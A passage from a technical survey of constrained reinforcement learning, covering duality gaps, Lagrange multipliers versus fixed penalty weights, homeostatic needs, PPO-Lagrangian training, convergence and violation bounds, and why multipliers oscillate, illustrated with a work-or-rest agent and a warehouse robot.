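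The theorem also assumes that the agent can use any policy at all, whereas a neural network can represent only some. Let $\epsilon$ bound the total difference in action probabilities, in any state, between an arbitrary policy and the closest one that the network can represent. If rewards and costs never exceed $B$ in size, Paternain and colleagues show that the value of the dual problem falls short of $P^*$ by at most

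$$B\,(1+\lambda_\epsilon)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\lambda_\epsilon$ is the multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. With $B=1$, $\lambda_\epsilon=1$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the shortfall is at most 2, on a return that can be as high as 100.

A nearly correct value doesn't guarantee that the network can represent a policy that attains it. If the work-or-rest agent must take the same action at every step, the dual value is still 0.3, but its only feasible policy is to rest forever and earn nothing. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most networks in use are limited in a related way, since they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions.

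Their small experiment agrees with the theory. An agent must cross one of two bridges on a grid to reach a goal, and must avoid the shorter, unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When an exact shortest-path algorithm found the best policy for each multiplier, the gap effectively vanished. When the agent took only one step of policy improvement per multiplier, the gap shrank more slowly. Grouping grid cells and making the agent act the same way in every cell of a group widened the gap, and with the largest groups the agent failed to learn a successful policy.

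Uncertainty about transition probabilities can bring the duality gap back. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a small problem in which the agent must meet its limit across a range of possible transition probabilities. The gap is positive, and it disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. Each policy has its own worst case, so worst-case return and cost are no longer linear in one set of visit frequencies. A designer faces this situation when they don't know how fast a battery will drain and want a guarantee for every plausible rate.

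### What a fixed weight can achieve

Designers often choose a fixed weight instead of searching for the multiplier, but a weight that is too high for one task can be too low for another. Suppose the weight is 2 for the work-or-rest agent. Work then has a net reward of $1-2=-1$, so the agent always rests, although its limit would allow it to work 30% of the time. If the reward for work later rises to 3, the net reward becomes 1 and the agent always works. Its mean cost is then 1, more than three times the limit.

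Candia-Rivera suggests that subtracting $\lambda$ times a homeostatic cost from the task reward may stop task success from compensating for internal instability. With a constant $\lambda$ and a bounded penalty, task success can still compensate if the reward is large enough, as it is in this example at 3. A very large $\lambda$ prevents this only by making the agent give up work that its limit would permit.

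The suggestion can still be right for some penalties. Candia-Rivera leaves the penalty's shape open. If the penalty grows without bound as a variable approaches a lethal value, no finite task reward can make up for reaching that value. How close the agent comes would still depend on $\lambda$ and on the size of the task reward.

Candia-Rivera also proposes that internal variables adjust a "temperature" that controls how randomly the agent chooses between actions. In the example, this can't keep work within the 30% limit. With two actions, such an agent chooses the better one at least half the time at any temperature, so it works at least 50% of the time when work has a positive net reward.

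A fixed weight does better when it applies to the excess of the average cost over its limit, and not to every unit of cost. The work-or-rest agent would then maximize

$$p-2\,(p-0.3)_+$$

This rises until $p=0.3$ and falls afterwards, so the agent works exactly as much as it should. Any weight above the true multiplier has the same effect. If the reward for work is 3, a weight of 2 fails again and the designer needs a weight above 3. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties on violations from their criticism for this reason. But such penalties are awkward in reinforcement learning, because the excess depends on the average over the whole policy and can't be split into a reward for each step.

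Ramirez and colleagues argue against ordinary fixed weights partly because they take more work to tune. In their example, a neural network could keep at most half of its connections. Finding a suitable weight took seven complete training runs, two to bracket the target and five to close in on it, while a constrained method needed one. A limit also has units that a designer understands, such as the share of time below 20% charge, while a weight only has meaning relative to the task reward. They are also concerned about accountability, because anyone can see that a limit has gone from 1% to 5%, but halving a weight looks like routine tuning, even if it lets the battery run low just as often. They still recommend fixed weights for soft preferences, where no particular level matters.

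Experimental comparisons in reinforcement learning are less clear. *SafeDojo* (2026) covers a robot arm that must finish a task without touching obstacles, so its constraint is not a need. On one simulated task, an agent whose weight adapted during training finished the task in 60% of episodes and finished it without a collision in 48%. With adaptation turned off, the figures were 68% and 46%. The difference in collision-free finishes is too small to show whether adaptation helps. The starting weight mattered much more, even though the weight could adapt. The agent finished without a collision in 38% of episodes when the weight started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 policy updates, so the weight had little time to move away from a poor starting value.

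### Slack needs and binding needs

When there is no duality gap, the best policy $\pi^*$ and the best multiplier $\lambda^*$ satisfy

$$\lambda^*\big(J_C(\pi^*)-d\big)=0$$

At the price $\lambda^*$, no policy can score more than $P^*$. The policy $\pi^*$ scores $P^*$ plus $\lambda^*$ times its unused allowance, so either the price or the unused allowance must be zero, a condition called complementary slackness.

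A slack need has no effect on a homeostatic agent's behavior. If the work-or-rest agent had a limit of 1.2, the agent could never reach it, so the multiplier would be 0 and the agent would work all the time. When the multiplier is positive, the agent uses up its whole allowance. A warehouse robot that may have a low battery for up to 1% of its shift will use the full 1% if that lets it make more deliveries.

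The multiplier is set for the whole policy and doesn't rise as the battery drains. At 25% charge, the robot turns towards the dock because carrying on has a high expected cost, even though the multiplier is the same as at 60%. A slack need may start to bind during training if the robot learns routes that drain its battery faster.

A robot rewarded only for reducing its drive would charge from 45% to 60% whenever it could. A constrained robot with a band from 20% to 100%, and a cost only outside it, would keep delivering at 45% and leave just in time to reach the dock at about 20%. If an aisle might be blocked, it would leave earlier, but only early enough to keep its expected cost within the limit.

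The constraint is better when the harm starts at a known threshold and the designer wants the agent to devote the rest of its effort to its task. A set point is better when every deviation does some harm, or when the designer doesn't know where the danger begins. A controller for blood glucose, for example, shouldn't hold a patient at the lowest level that counts as safe. The designer can also combine the two by setting the band well inside the safe range, or by adding a small drive-reduction reward to the task reward. The small reward makes the robot top up when it has nothing more valuable to do, while the constraint protects the band if deliveries become more valuable.

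Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that animals resemble the constrained agent more than the drive-reducing one. In their view, physiological variables have lethal limits, so a drive is mainly a minimum standard to meet, not a quantity to maximize. They add that no scalar reward can express such a goal, because a constraint can violate the axiom of independence, under which mixing two options with the same third option should never reverse a preference between them.

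The work-or-rest agent reverses its preference when each option is mixed equally with resting. Before mixing, it prefers resting all the time to working half the time, because working half the time breaks its limit. Mixing reduces the work to a quarter of the time, which is feasible and earns 0.25. Resting all the time is unchanged and earns nothing, so the agent now prefers the option that includes work. The mathematics is sound, but it applies to an animal only if its needs are limits on averages. A lethal limit isn't obviously a limit on an average, since an animal that dies of thirst can't make up for it by drinking more later.

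### Multipliers as models of regulation

Two papers from late 2026 use multipliers to describe how organisms regulate themselves. In both, some results follow from the mathematics of constraints, but the link to biology is an assumption.

Balduzzi (2026), in *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale*, is mainly about why things feel good or bad. An appendix treats metabolism as a constraint. A simulated organism maximizes the sum of its objectives $U_t$ while a metabolic gain $m_t$ stays above a minimum at every step:

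$$\max\sum_t U_t\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad m_t\ge m_{\min}\quad\text{for all }t$$

The gain depends on an energy reserve $E$ through $m=E/(E+E_0)$, where $E_0$ is a constant, so it levels off when the reserve is large. The minimum is the point at which the organism has to act, not the point of death. A standard CMDP has a single multiplier, but here each time step has its own, which Balduzzi calls "homeostatic pressure". The pressure is zero while energy is ample and rises the further energy falls.

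In the simulation, the organism could either use energy to earn reward or forage to refill its reserve. The reserve started full, so the constraint was slack at first. In every system Balduzzi simulated, the reserve fell as the organism learned to use energy, until the constraint was binding. Complementary slackness predicts this behaviour, since the organism had no reason to keep more energy than its limit required.

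The paper also reports that valence, its measure of feeling, was close to zero while the constraint was slack, and became negative and several times larger in magnitude once the constraint was binding. The multipliers don't cause this, because they don't appear in the definition of valence. Balduzzi defines valence as the rate at which internal signals change the logarithm of the system's responsiveness. In this model that is the rate of change of $\log m$. Without foraging, a leaking reserve lowers $\log m$ at a rate proportional to $E_0/(E+E_0)$. If $E_0=1$, the rate is five times as high at a reserve of 1 as at a reserve of 9. The result therefore comes from the shape chosen for $m$. The simulation assumes, and can't test, the hypothesis that this quantity corresponds to something an organism feels.

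He and Wu (2026), in *The Lagrangian Brain*, make a broader proposal. They postulate that everything a brain circuit knows or wants acts on it as a constraint, and that neurons and synapses carry the multipliers. For a constraint with violation $c_k(x)$ in neural state $x$, the multiplier $\theta_k$ changes according to

$$\tau_k\,\dot\theta_k=c_k(x)-\rho_k\,\theta_k$$

The parameter $\tau_k$ sets how slowly the multiplier reacts, and $\rho_k$ sets how fast it decays. The multiplier grows while the constraint is violated and pushes the state back. It can overshoot, which He and Wu connect with brain rhythms. If $\tau_k$ is infinite, the multiplier is a fixed weight.

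If certain neurons must not all be active together, this equation implies that they excite the cell carrying the multiplier and that it inhibits them in return. It also implies that at rest this cell is active only when the constraint is binding, so the inhibition obeys complementary slackness. He and Wu also show that without a leak the constraint holds exactly at rest, however strong the constant drive against it. They compare this with the feedback that keeps a cell's chemistry within livable bounds.

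Regulation is exact only if the multiplier does not leak. When the multiplier stops changing, $c_k=\rho_k\theta_k$, so any leak leaves a lasting violation that grows with the force needed. With a leak of $\rho_k=0.1$ and a required force of 2, the state stays 0.2 beyond its bound. An organism whose multipliers leaked would behave somewhat like an agent with a fixed weight, and would drift further out of range when the opposing drive was stronger.

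He and Wu's main experiments are on machines. A network built from multipliers solved 99.99% of 422,786 very hard Sudoku puzzles within its computing budget, and without its integrating multipliers it solved none. The mechanism can therefore enforce many constraints at once, but the Sudoku results don't show whether neurons use it. Some existing findings are consistent with neurons using it, such as evidence that certain inhibitory cells most strongly inhibit the cells that excite them most. A more specific test would be the paper's prediction that some inhibitory cells stay silent until their combined input reaches a fixed level, and then hold it at that level however strong the drive becomes.

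Most of the constraints in this theory concern patterns of neural activity rather than the state of the body. The closest to a homeostatic need is the brain's energy budget. He and Wu assign its multiplier to adenosine, a sleep-promoting substance that builds up as the waking brain uses energy. Adenosine does behave like an accumulating price, but He and Wu postulate this role, and none of the four main experiments involves an energy budget.

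## Primal-dual learning and what it guarantees

A designer can rarely work out the right multiplier in advance, because it depends on how fast the battery drains, how far away the dock is and what each delivery is worth. Primal-dual learning finds it during training by alternating between a primal step, which improves the policy at the current multiplier, and a dual step, which raises or lowers the multiplier according to the measured cost. As long as the multiplier stays bounded, the average cost over a long training run will be at most slightly above the limit. But the final policy may still exceed the limit by a large margin.

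### One round of PPO-Lagrangian

A common version for neural networks is PPO-Lagrangian. It builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that restricts how far the policy can move in one update. Each round goes as follows:

1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes and records every state, action, reward and cost.
2. The algorithm averages the episode totals to estimate the return and the cost, $\hat J_C$.
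3. Two separate networks, called critics, learn to predict future reward and future cost from each state.
4. The critics give two advantages for each recorded action. $A_R$ is how much more reward the action brings than the policy's average from that state, and $A_C$ is how much more cost. The algorithm combines them into $A=(A_R-\lambda A_C)/(1+\lambda)$.
5. PPO makes actions with a positive $A$ more likely and actions with a negative $A$ less likely.
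6. The multiplier changes to $\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta(\hat J_C-d)\big)$, where $\eta$ is its step size.

If $\lambda=9$, an action with $A_R=2$ and $A_C=0.5$ has a combined advantage of $(2-4.5)/10=-0.25$, so the policy learns to avoid it even though it helps with the task. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ stops the policy updates from growing with the multiplier and doesn't change the sign. Two critics are useful because a single critic for $R-\lambda C$ would go out of date whenever $\lambda$ changed.

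The *Lagrangian Methods* page in the documentation for SafePO, an open-source library, sets a cost limit of 25 per episode, an initial multiplier of 0.001 and a multiplier learning rate of 0.035, with one multiplier update per round. The policy and critics have a learning rate of 0.0003, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the cost counts steps with a low battery and a shift lasts 1,000 steps, a limit of 25 allows the battery to be low 2.5% of the time. In an example from the documentation for another library, OmniSafe, also titled *Lagrangian Methods*, training lasts 10 million steps in rounds of 20,000, so the multiplier is updated only 500 times. According to the OmniSafe page, the results are sensitive to the multiplier's initial value and learning rate. If either is too large, the agent may earn little reward, and if either is too small, it may break its limit.

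SafePO updates the multiplier with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, instead of applying the rule in step 6 directly. With an episode cost of 50 and a limit of 25, the plain rule would raise the multiplier by $0.035\times25=0.875$, but Adam's first step is about 0.035 however large the violation is.

Discounting can also weaken the multiplier's effect on the policy. The multiplier responds to the undiscounted cost of whole episodes, but at $\gamma=0.99$ a cost critic gives a low battery 300 steps ahead only about 5% of its full weight. If the battery takes that long to drain, the policy gets little credit for charging early, and the multiplier may have to rise much higher to compensate. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) deliberately uses this combination to handle constraints on averages and other quantities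 that a critic can't learn directly. It trains the policy on a discounted "guiding" penalty and adjusts the multiplier by the original constraint.

### Training the work-or-rest agent

The work-or-rest agent shows how the multiplier changes over a whole run. The agent should work 30% of the time, and its best multiplier is 1. Suppose it finds the exact best policy for each multiplier and rests if there is a tie, with $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda$ starting at 0.

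At first the agent always works. Its cost of 1 is 0.7 above the limit of 0.3, so the multiplier rises by 0.07 per update and passes 1 after 15 updates, reaching 1.05. The agent then switches to resting all the time, which puts its cost 0.3 below the limit, and the multiplier falls by 0.03 per update, to 1.02 and then 0.99. At 0.99 the agent works again, and the multiplier rises to 1.06. From the 16th update onwards the pattern repeats every ten updates, and the agent works in three of each ten.

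| Updates so far | Multiplier | Share of updates spent working |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.05 | 100% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 30.1% |

The running average tends to the limit, but no policy in the run works 30% of the time. Each policy either exceeds the limit by 0.7 or does no work.

A neural network that learns in small steps changes its behaviour more gradually, which can make the violations last longer. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained such an agent on their task of dividing time between a hub and two regions. The agent should have begun to stay in one region when that region's multiplier passed 1, after about 382,000 short runs. It did so only about 8,000 runs later, because it first had to relearn the behaviour, and the multiplier kept rising during the delay.

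### A bound on the average violation

The multiplier's update rule alone gives a bound on the average violation. Taking the maximum with zero can only raise the multiplier, so

$$\lambda_{t+1}\ge\lambda_t+\eta\big(J_C(\pi_t)-d\big)$$

Adding this up over $T$ updates cancels all the multipliers except the first and the last:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(J_C(\pi_t)-d\big)\le\frac{\lambda_T-\lambda_0}{\eta T}$$

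After 1,000 updates of the work-or-rest agent, the right-hand side is $1/(0.1\times1000)=0.01$. The average excess equals this value exactly because the multiplier was never clipped at zero.

The derivation assumes nothing about the policy, so the bound holds for a deep network even if the network learns badly. But the bound is useful only while the multiplier stays bounded. If no policy can meet the limit, or the network can't find one, the multiplier grows in proportion to $T$ and the bound never shrinks. A multiplier still climbing steadily at the end of training suggests one of these two problems.

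The bound also requires the plain update rule. Using Adam breaks the first inequality, and so does capping the multiplier, as many convergence proofs do. If the algorithm estimates costs from a few episodes, the bound applies to the estimated costs.

Smaller steps prolong the initial violation. With $\eta=0.01$, the agent works for the first 143 updates instead of the first 15. Starting the multiplier close to its final value would avoid most of the violation, if the designer could guess that value well.

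### Convergence with a slow multiplier

An older kind of proof, which Borkar applied to constrained Markov decision processes in 2005, makes the multiplier move much more slowly than the policy. Let $\alpha_k$ be the step size of the policy at update $k$ and $\eta_k$ that of the multiplier. Tessler and colleagues require

$$\sum_k\alpha_k=\sum_k\eta_k=\infty,\qquad \sum_k\big(\alpha_k^2+\eta_k^2\big)<\infty,\qquad \frac{\eta_k}{\alpha_k}\to0$$

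For example, $\alpha_k=k^{-0.6}$ and $\eta_k=1/k$ meet these conditions. Each sequence sums to infinity, so the algorithm can't get stuck merely because its steps have become too small. Their squares have a finite sum, so the effect of noise dies out. Because the ratio $\eta_k/\alpha_k$ tends to zero, the policy has in effect finished adapting to each multiplier before the multiplier changes.

Tessler and colleagues prove that, under these conditions and some standard stability assumptions, the policy and the multiplier converge with probability one. The final policy meets the limit if every local minimum of the cost does. Their full algorithm adds a critic that learns faster than either, and its guarantee requires the local minima of the guiding penalty to meet the limit. The theorem gives no convergence rate, and the final policy may not be the best feasible one.

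This theory does not cover the work-or-rest agent. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) states the general result, which requires that the policy reached by the fast updates vary continuously with the multiplier. The work-or-rest agent's best policy jumps at $\lambda=1$. With shrinking step sizes, the multiplier would still approach 1, but the policy would keep switching between work and rest.

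The condition on local minima is also harder to meet for needs than for many other costs. Tessler and colleagues give the example of a robot with a limit on its average torque, the turning force of its motors. Zero torque always meets that limit, so reducing the cost leads to a policy that meets it too. But if a robot is low on charge at the far end of a warehouse, there may be no small change to its policy that gets it to the dock. Learning can then get stuck at a local minimum where the cost is still well above the limit.

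Deep learning implementations also violate the step-size conditions, because libraries typically keep $\eta$ fixed. SafePO's learning rate for the multiplier is more than a hundred times the policy's. The policy probably still adapts faster, since one pass over 20,000 steps in batches of 64 makes 313 policy updates for each multiplier update, but the ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's doesn't tend to zero.

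The experiments support a weaker claim than the theorem makes. Tessler and colleagues trained six simulated robots to move forward while using at most 25% torque on average, a limit meant to prolong the life of the motors. The final policies used 15.2%, 24%, 24.3%, 25.2%, 26% and 26.7%, so half were slightly over the limit. Torque use varied much more when the penalty weight was fixed. With a weight of 0.1, one robot used 13.9% but earned a reward of about zero, while another used 32.8%.

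### Violations that cancel

Training can also happen on the real machine, so some researchers count every violation during training. In their setting, the agent starts without knowing the transition probabilities, rewards or costs, and plays $K$ episodes of fixed length. Its regret is the total amount by which its policies fall short of the best feasible return.

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, analysed four algorithms for this setting. They proved that both the regret and the total violation grow no faster than about $\sqrt K$, so a hundred times as many episodes cuts the bound on the average per episode to a tenth. But the four algorithms don't share one definition of total violation:

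$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big)_+\qquad\text{or}\qquad\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big)$$

Two of the algorithms solve a linear programme before each episode. They bound the left-hand sum, which counts only policies that exceed the limit, and they need only some feasible policy to exist. The dual and primal-dual algorithms need a strictly feasible policy, and they bound only the right-hand sum, in which policies below the limit offset those above it. After the work-or-rest agent's first 1,000 updates, the right-hand sum is 10 and will stay near 10 as training continues. The left-hand sum is 217 and will keep growing by an average of 0.21 per update.

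For a need, this means a week in which the robot hardly leaves its dock can offset a week in which it often runs out of charge. Measuring cost as the distance outside a band doesn't prevent this, because the difference between the cost and its limit can be negative even though the cost can't.

Linear programming gives the better guarantee but soon becomes impractical. For the warehouse robot's 50,500 states, with five actions and 1,000 steps per episode, the smaller of the two programmes would have about 250 million variables, and the larger about 13 trillion. The learner would have to solve either one again before every episode.

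All four algorithms also count how often the agent has tried each action in each state and treat rarely tried actions as better than the data suggest. A robot with continuous sensor readings almost never sees exactly the same state twice, so a deep network can't use these counts directly.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) shows how many more episodes learning can take when the limit is strict. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, its primal-dual algorithm needs about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to return a policy that is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return and exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$. This matches the lower bound for problems with no constraint. To return a policy with no violation, the algorithm needs about $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ episodes, or $(H/\zeta)^2$ times as many, where $\zeta$ measures how far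 below the limit some policy can get. If an episode has 100 steps and the most cautious policy has ten fewer low-battery steps than the limit allows, the factor is 100, and if it has only one fewer, the factor is 10,000. These results assume a finite set of states.

### Making the last policy converge

Several recent papers prove that the last iterate itself approaches the best feasible policy. A common method is to add a small regularization term to the Lagrangian:

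$$L(\pi,\lambda)+\tau\Big(\mathcal H(\pi)+\tfrac12\lambda^2\Big)$$

The entropy $\mathcal H(\pi)$ measures how random the policy is, and $\tau$ sets the strength of both terms. With the entropy term, the work-or-rest agent's best policy at multiplier $\lambda$ is to work with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{(\lambda-1)/\tau}}$$

This falls smoothly as $\lambda$ passes 1, whereas the original policy jumped. At $\tau=0.1$, the agent works exactly 30% of the time when the multiplier is about 1.085, so the multiplier can settle at that value.

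The $\lambda^2$ term makes the multiplier decay slightly at every update. This decay leaves a lasting violation, as the leak does in He and Wu's model of neurons. When the multiplier stops changing, $J_C-d=\tau\lambda$, so the agent works 40.4% of the time if $\tau=0.1$ and 31.0% if $\tau=0.01$. A designer can correct for this by tightening the limit. At $\tau=0.01$, a limit just below 0.29 makes the agent work 30% of the time. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, prove more generally that a suitable tightening removes the last policy's violation after enough updates.

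A smaller $\tau$ reduces the error but makes the policy change more sharply with the multiplier, so the learner must take smaller steps. This is part of why the proven rates are slow. The table gives the number of updates needed to bring both the shortfall in return and the violation below $\varepsilon$, ignoring constants. It also ignores logarithms, except in the second row. All rates assume a strictly feasible policy, a finite table of states and exact values for return and cost.

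| Method | Updates needed | Growth when $\varepsilon$ halves | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularized | $1/\varepsilon^6$ | 64 times | Proved for one constraint |
| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ | Very little | Episodes may start in any state; all best policies visit states equally often |
| Müller and colleagues, regularized | $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ | 1,024 times | Episodes of fixed length |
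| Lu and colleagues, one policy step per multiplier | $1/\varepsilon^5$ | 32 times | None |
| Lu and colleagues, with an accurate first policy | $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ | 11 times | First multiplier's problem almost solved |
| Lu and colleagues, nested | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 times | Every multiplier's problem almost solved |

The optimistic method takes a trial step, then uses the gradient at the trial point to take the real step. Its rate looks far better than those of the other methods, but it includes a problem-dependent constant that can be very large. The condition on starting states would also be awkward for a robot, which would have to begin some shifts in a distant aisle with a flat battery.

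*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) handles several constraints and also covers the harder case in which the agent doesn't know its environment. It proves that total violation without cancellation grows no faster than about $K^{0.93}$. At that rate, halving the bound on the average violation takes roughly 20,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times for $\sqrt K$. Two other Lagrangian methods have reached $\sqrt K$ without cancellation, but both require heavy computation. One is in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023). The other, which *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) credits to Ghosh and colleagues, has a running time that can grow exponentially.

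The regularized method does better in practice than its bound suggests. Müller and colleagues tested it on a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, in which reward and constraint conflicted. The ordinary primal-dual algorithm kept violating the constraint throughout the run, while the regularized one settled on a safe, near-optimal policy. They had to choose its parameters by trial and error because the theorem's values would have required many more episodes to show a benefit.

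*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest recent rates and removes the condition on starting states. If the first policy is accurate enough, taking $N$ policy steps per multiplier update reduces the requirement to about $1/\varepsilon^{2+3/2^N}$. The exponent is 3.5 for one step and 2.75 for two, so most of the benefit comes from the first few steps. On a problem with one state and two actions, much like the work-or-rest agent, the paper's method converged to the best feasible policy, while an ordinary primal-dual method oscillated.

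No theorem of this kind covers PPO-Lagrangian with a deep network. Ding and colleagues and Lu and colleagues extend their results to policies built from fixed features, but for $\varepsilon=0.1$ those features must approximate values with an error on the order of $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-4}$, respectively. A deep network learns its own features, and we usually can't check its values to that accuracy.

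### Safety from the first episode

All of these methods may break the limit early in training. As Müller and colleagues point out, an agent that starts with no knowledge of the costs can't tell that an action is unsafe without trying it. Avoiding violations altogether requires some prior knowledge, usually a policy already known to be safe.

Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, assume such a policy is available and meets the limit by a known margin $\xi$. The simplest version of their algorithm, for a problem with one step per episode, runs the safe policy until the estimate of that policy's safety is accurate to within half the margin. Then it picks the policy with the highest optimistic return among those that meet the limit even under a pessimistic estimate. The number of episodes that need the safe policy grows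 only logarithmically with $K$, but in proportion to $1/\xi^2$, so halving the margin quadruples it.

Their full algorithm extends this to longer episodes. Its regret grows as $\sqrt K/\xi$, and with high probability every policy it runs meets the limit. It assumes a single constraint, and transitions, rewards and costs that are linear in known features. Earlier work had achieved the same for environments with a finite set of states.

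Zero violation here still refers to expected cost. Kitamura and colleagues argue that a limit at every step can be too strict, and give the example of a drone that can briefly use a lot of energy but must not run out of battery. A limit on expected energy use allows the burst but doesn't rule out an empty battery in an unlucky episode.

A warehouse robot that starts each shift at the dock with enough charge may already have a suitable safe policy, which is to stay there. The foraging agent in Yoshida's experiment had no such policy because it had to find out which of three places held food.

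The confidence estimates are a larger obstacle for deep networks, because the proofs need guaranteed error bars on return and cost. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), which also requires safety throughout learning, assumes in its theory Gaussian noise and a smooth environment, with known constants that a designer will rarely have for a real robot.

### Which policy to deploy

The easiest choice is the last policy, which Lu and colleagues note is what people normally use. If the work-or-rest agent's training stops at a random point late in the run, there is a 30% chance that the last policy makes the agent work all the time, with a cost more than three times the limit. A regularized method makes the last policy much safer to use when the method's theory applies. With a deep network, it is sensible to measure the saved policy's cost on new episodes, since the average cost over training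 is a poor estimate of it.

The classical guarantee applies to a mixture policy, which picks one of the saved policies at random. After 1,000 updates, the work-or-rest agent's mixture works in 31% of its shifts. Leaving out the first 15 policies lowers this to just under 30%. But each shift is still all work or all rest, which could overheat a motor. If the designer drew a policy only once for each of 100 robots, about 30 of them would permanently exceed their limit. Lu and colleagues object to mixtures for this reason and because the designer has to store every policy from training. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues explain that averaging the networks' weights isn't a substitute, because the guarantee applies to the average of the policies, not of their parameters.

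Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead give the multiplier to the policy as an extra input. During training, they sample states and multipliers across their ranges and teach the policy $\pi(a\mid s,\lambda)$ to maximize $R-\lambda C$ for each multiplier. The multiplier adapts only after deployment, when the agent repeatedly acts for a fixed number of steps, measures its cost and updates $\lambda$ by the usual rule.

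They prove that the long-run average cost then meets the limit with probability one. The long-run reward falls short of the optimum by at most $\eta B^2/2$, where $B$ is the largest possible difference between the cost in one step and the limit. For the work-or-rest agent with $\eta=0.1$ and $B=0.7$, this bound is about 0.025 per step. The theorem assumes that a strictly feasible policy exists, that cost measurements are unbiased, and that the agent follows an exactly optimal policy for each multiplier. A deep network will satisfy the last assumption only approximately.

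In their largest test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. This is good evidence that a changing multiplier can divide an agent's time correctly, but the agent had no other task competing for its time.

The multiplier in this design tracks how far the agent has fallen behind on its requirement. It rises when the agent neglects the requirement and falls as the agent catches up, rather like hunger. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also adds a running record $z$ of the constraint to the state and changes the reward by $\Phi(z_t)-\Phi(z_{t+1})$, where $\Phi$ is a potential function. This term has the same form as Keramati and Gutkin's drive reduction, but it uses the record of past costs instead of the body's internal variables.

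Freezing the multiplier after training removes this feedback. The work-or-rest agent works forever if its multiplier stops at 0.99 and rests forever if it stops at 1.02. Freezing is harmless if the need is slack, or if only one policy is best at the final multiplier.

A policy that meets its limit exactly can still fail later if it can't adjust. Suppose the agent has learned to work 30% of the time, and hotter weather then doubles the cost of work. Its mean cost rises to 0.6, twice the limit. An agent that keeps updating its multiplier, with $\eta=0.1$, would raise it by 0.17 after each period of work and lower it by 0.03 after each period of rest. It would end up working 15% of the time, bringing its mean cost back to 0.3 without retraining. The agent only has to keep measuring its cost after deployment, which is usually easy for a battery level or a motor temperature.

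## Why the multiplier oscillates and how to damp it

In primal-dual training, the cost often swings above and below its limit for much of the run. The work-or-rest agent flips because its best policy jumps, but the cost can also swing when the policy changes smoothly. The multiplier adds up past violations, so it keeps rising until the cost is back at its limit. By then the multiplier is too high, and it pushes the cost well below the limit before it has had time to fall. Control engineers call this accumulation of past errors integral control, and several remedies come from their field.

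### Policy and multiplier as an oscillator

Platt and Barr analysed these dynamics in 1988 for neural networks with constraints. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, applied the analysis to reinforcement learning. Let $x$ be the policy's parameters, $f(x)$ the negative of the return, and $g(x)=J_C-d$ the excess of the cost over its limit. Training then changes the parameters and the multiplier at the rates

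$$\dot x=-\nabla f-\lambda\nabla g,\qquad \dot\lambda=K_I\,g$$

Here $K_I$ is the multiplier's step size, written $\eta$ in the previous section. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\ddot x+A\,\dot x+K_I\,g\,\nabla g=0,\qquad A=\nabla^2 f+\lambda\nabla^2 g$$

A weight on a spring obeys an equation of the same form. The first term is the acceleration of the parameters. The last term is the spring, which pulls the policy back towards its limit with a force that grows with the excess and with $K_I$. The middle term is friction, which depends on the curvature of the return and the cost. It is strong if each extra unit of cost brings less return than the one before.

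Platt and Barr proved that the swings die out and the constraint ends up satisfied if $A$ is positive definite, meaning that friction opposes motion in every direction. The work-or-rest agent has no friction because its return and cost are both linear in the share of time it works. In a deep network, $A$ can be negative in some directions, which would make swings grow.

Suppose the warehouse robot may have a low battery for 25 steps per shift, and its cost reaches this limit while the multiplier is still zero. The reward for deliveries pushes the cost up by 2 steps per update, and each unit of the multiplier pushes it down by 1. If $y$ is the excess and there is no friction, then

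$$\dot y=2-\lambda,\qquad \dot\lambda=K_I\,y$$

With $K_I=0.01$, the solution is $y=20\sin(t/10)$ and $\lambda=2-2\cos(t/10)$, where $t$ counts updates.

| Update | Low-battery steps per shift | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 16 | 45 | 2 |
| 31 | 25 | 4 |
| 47 | 5 | 2 |
| 63 | 25 | 0 |

The multiplier peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost. It has its correct value of 2 when the cost is furthest from the limit. Stooke and colleagues found the same lag when they trained a simulated four-legged robot, and they point out that it is typical of badly tuned integral controllers.

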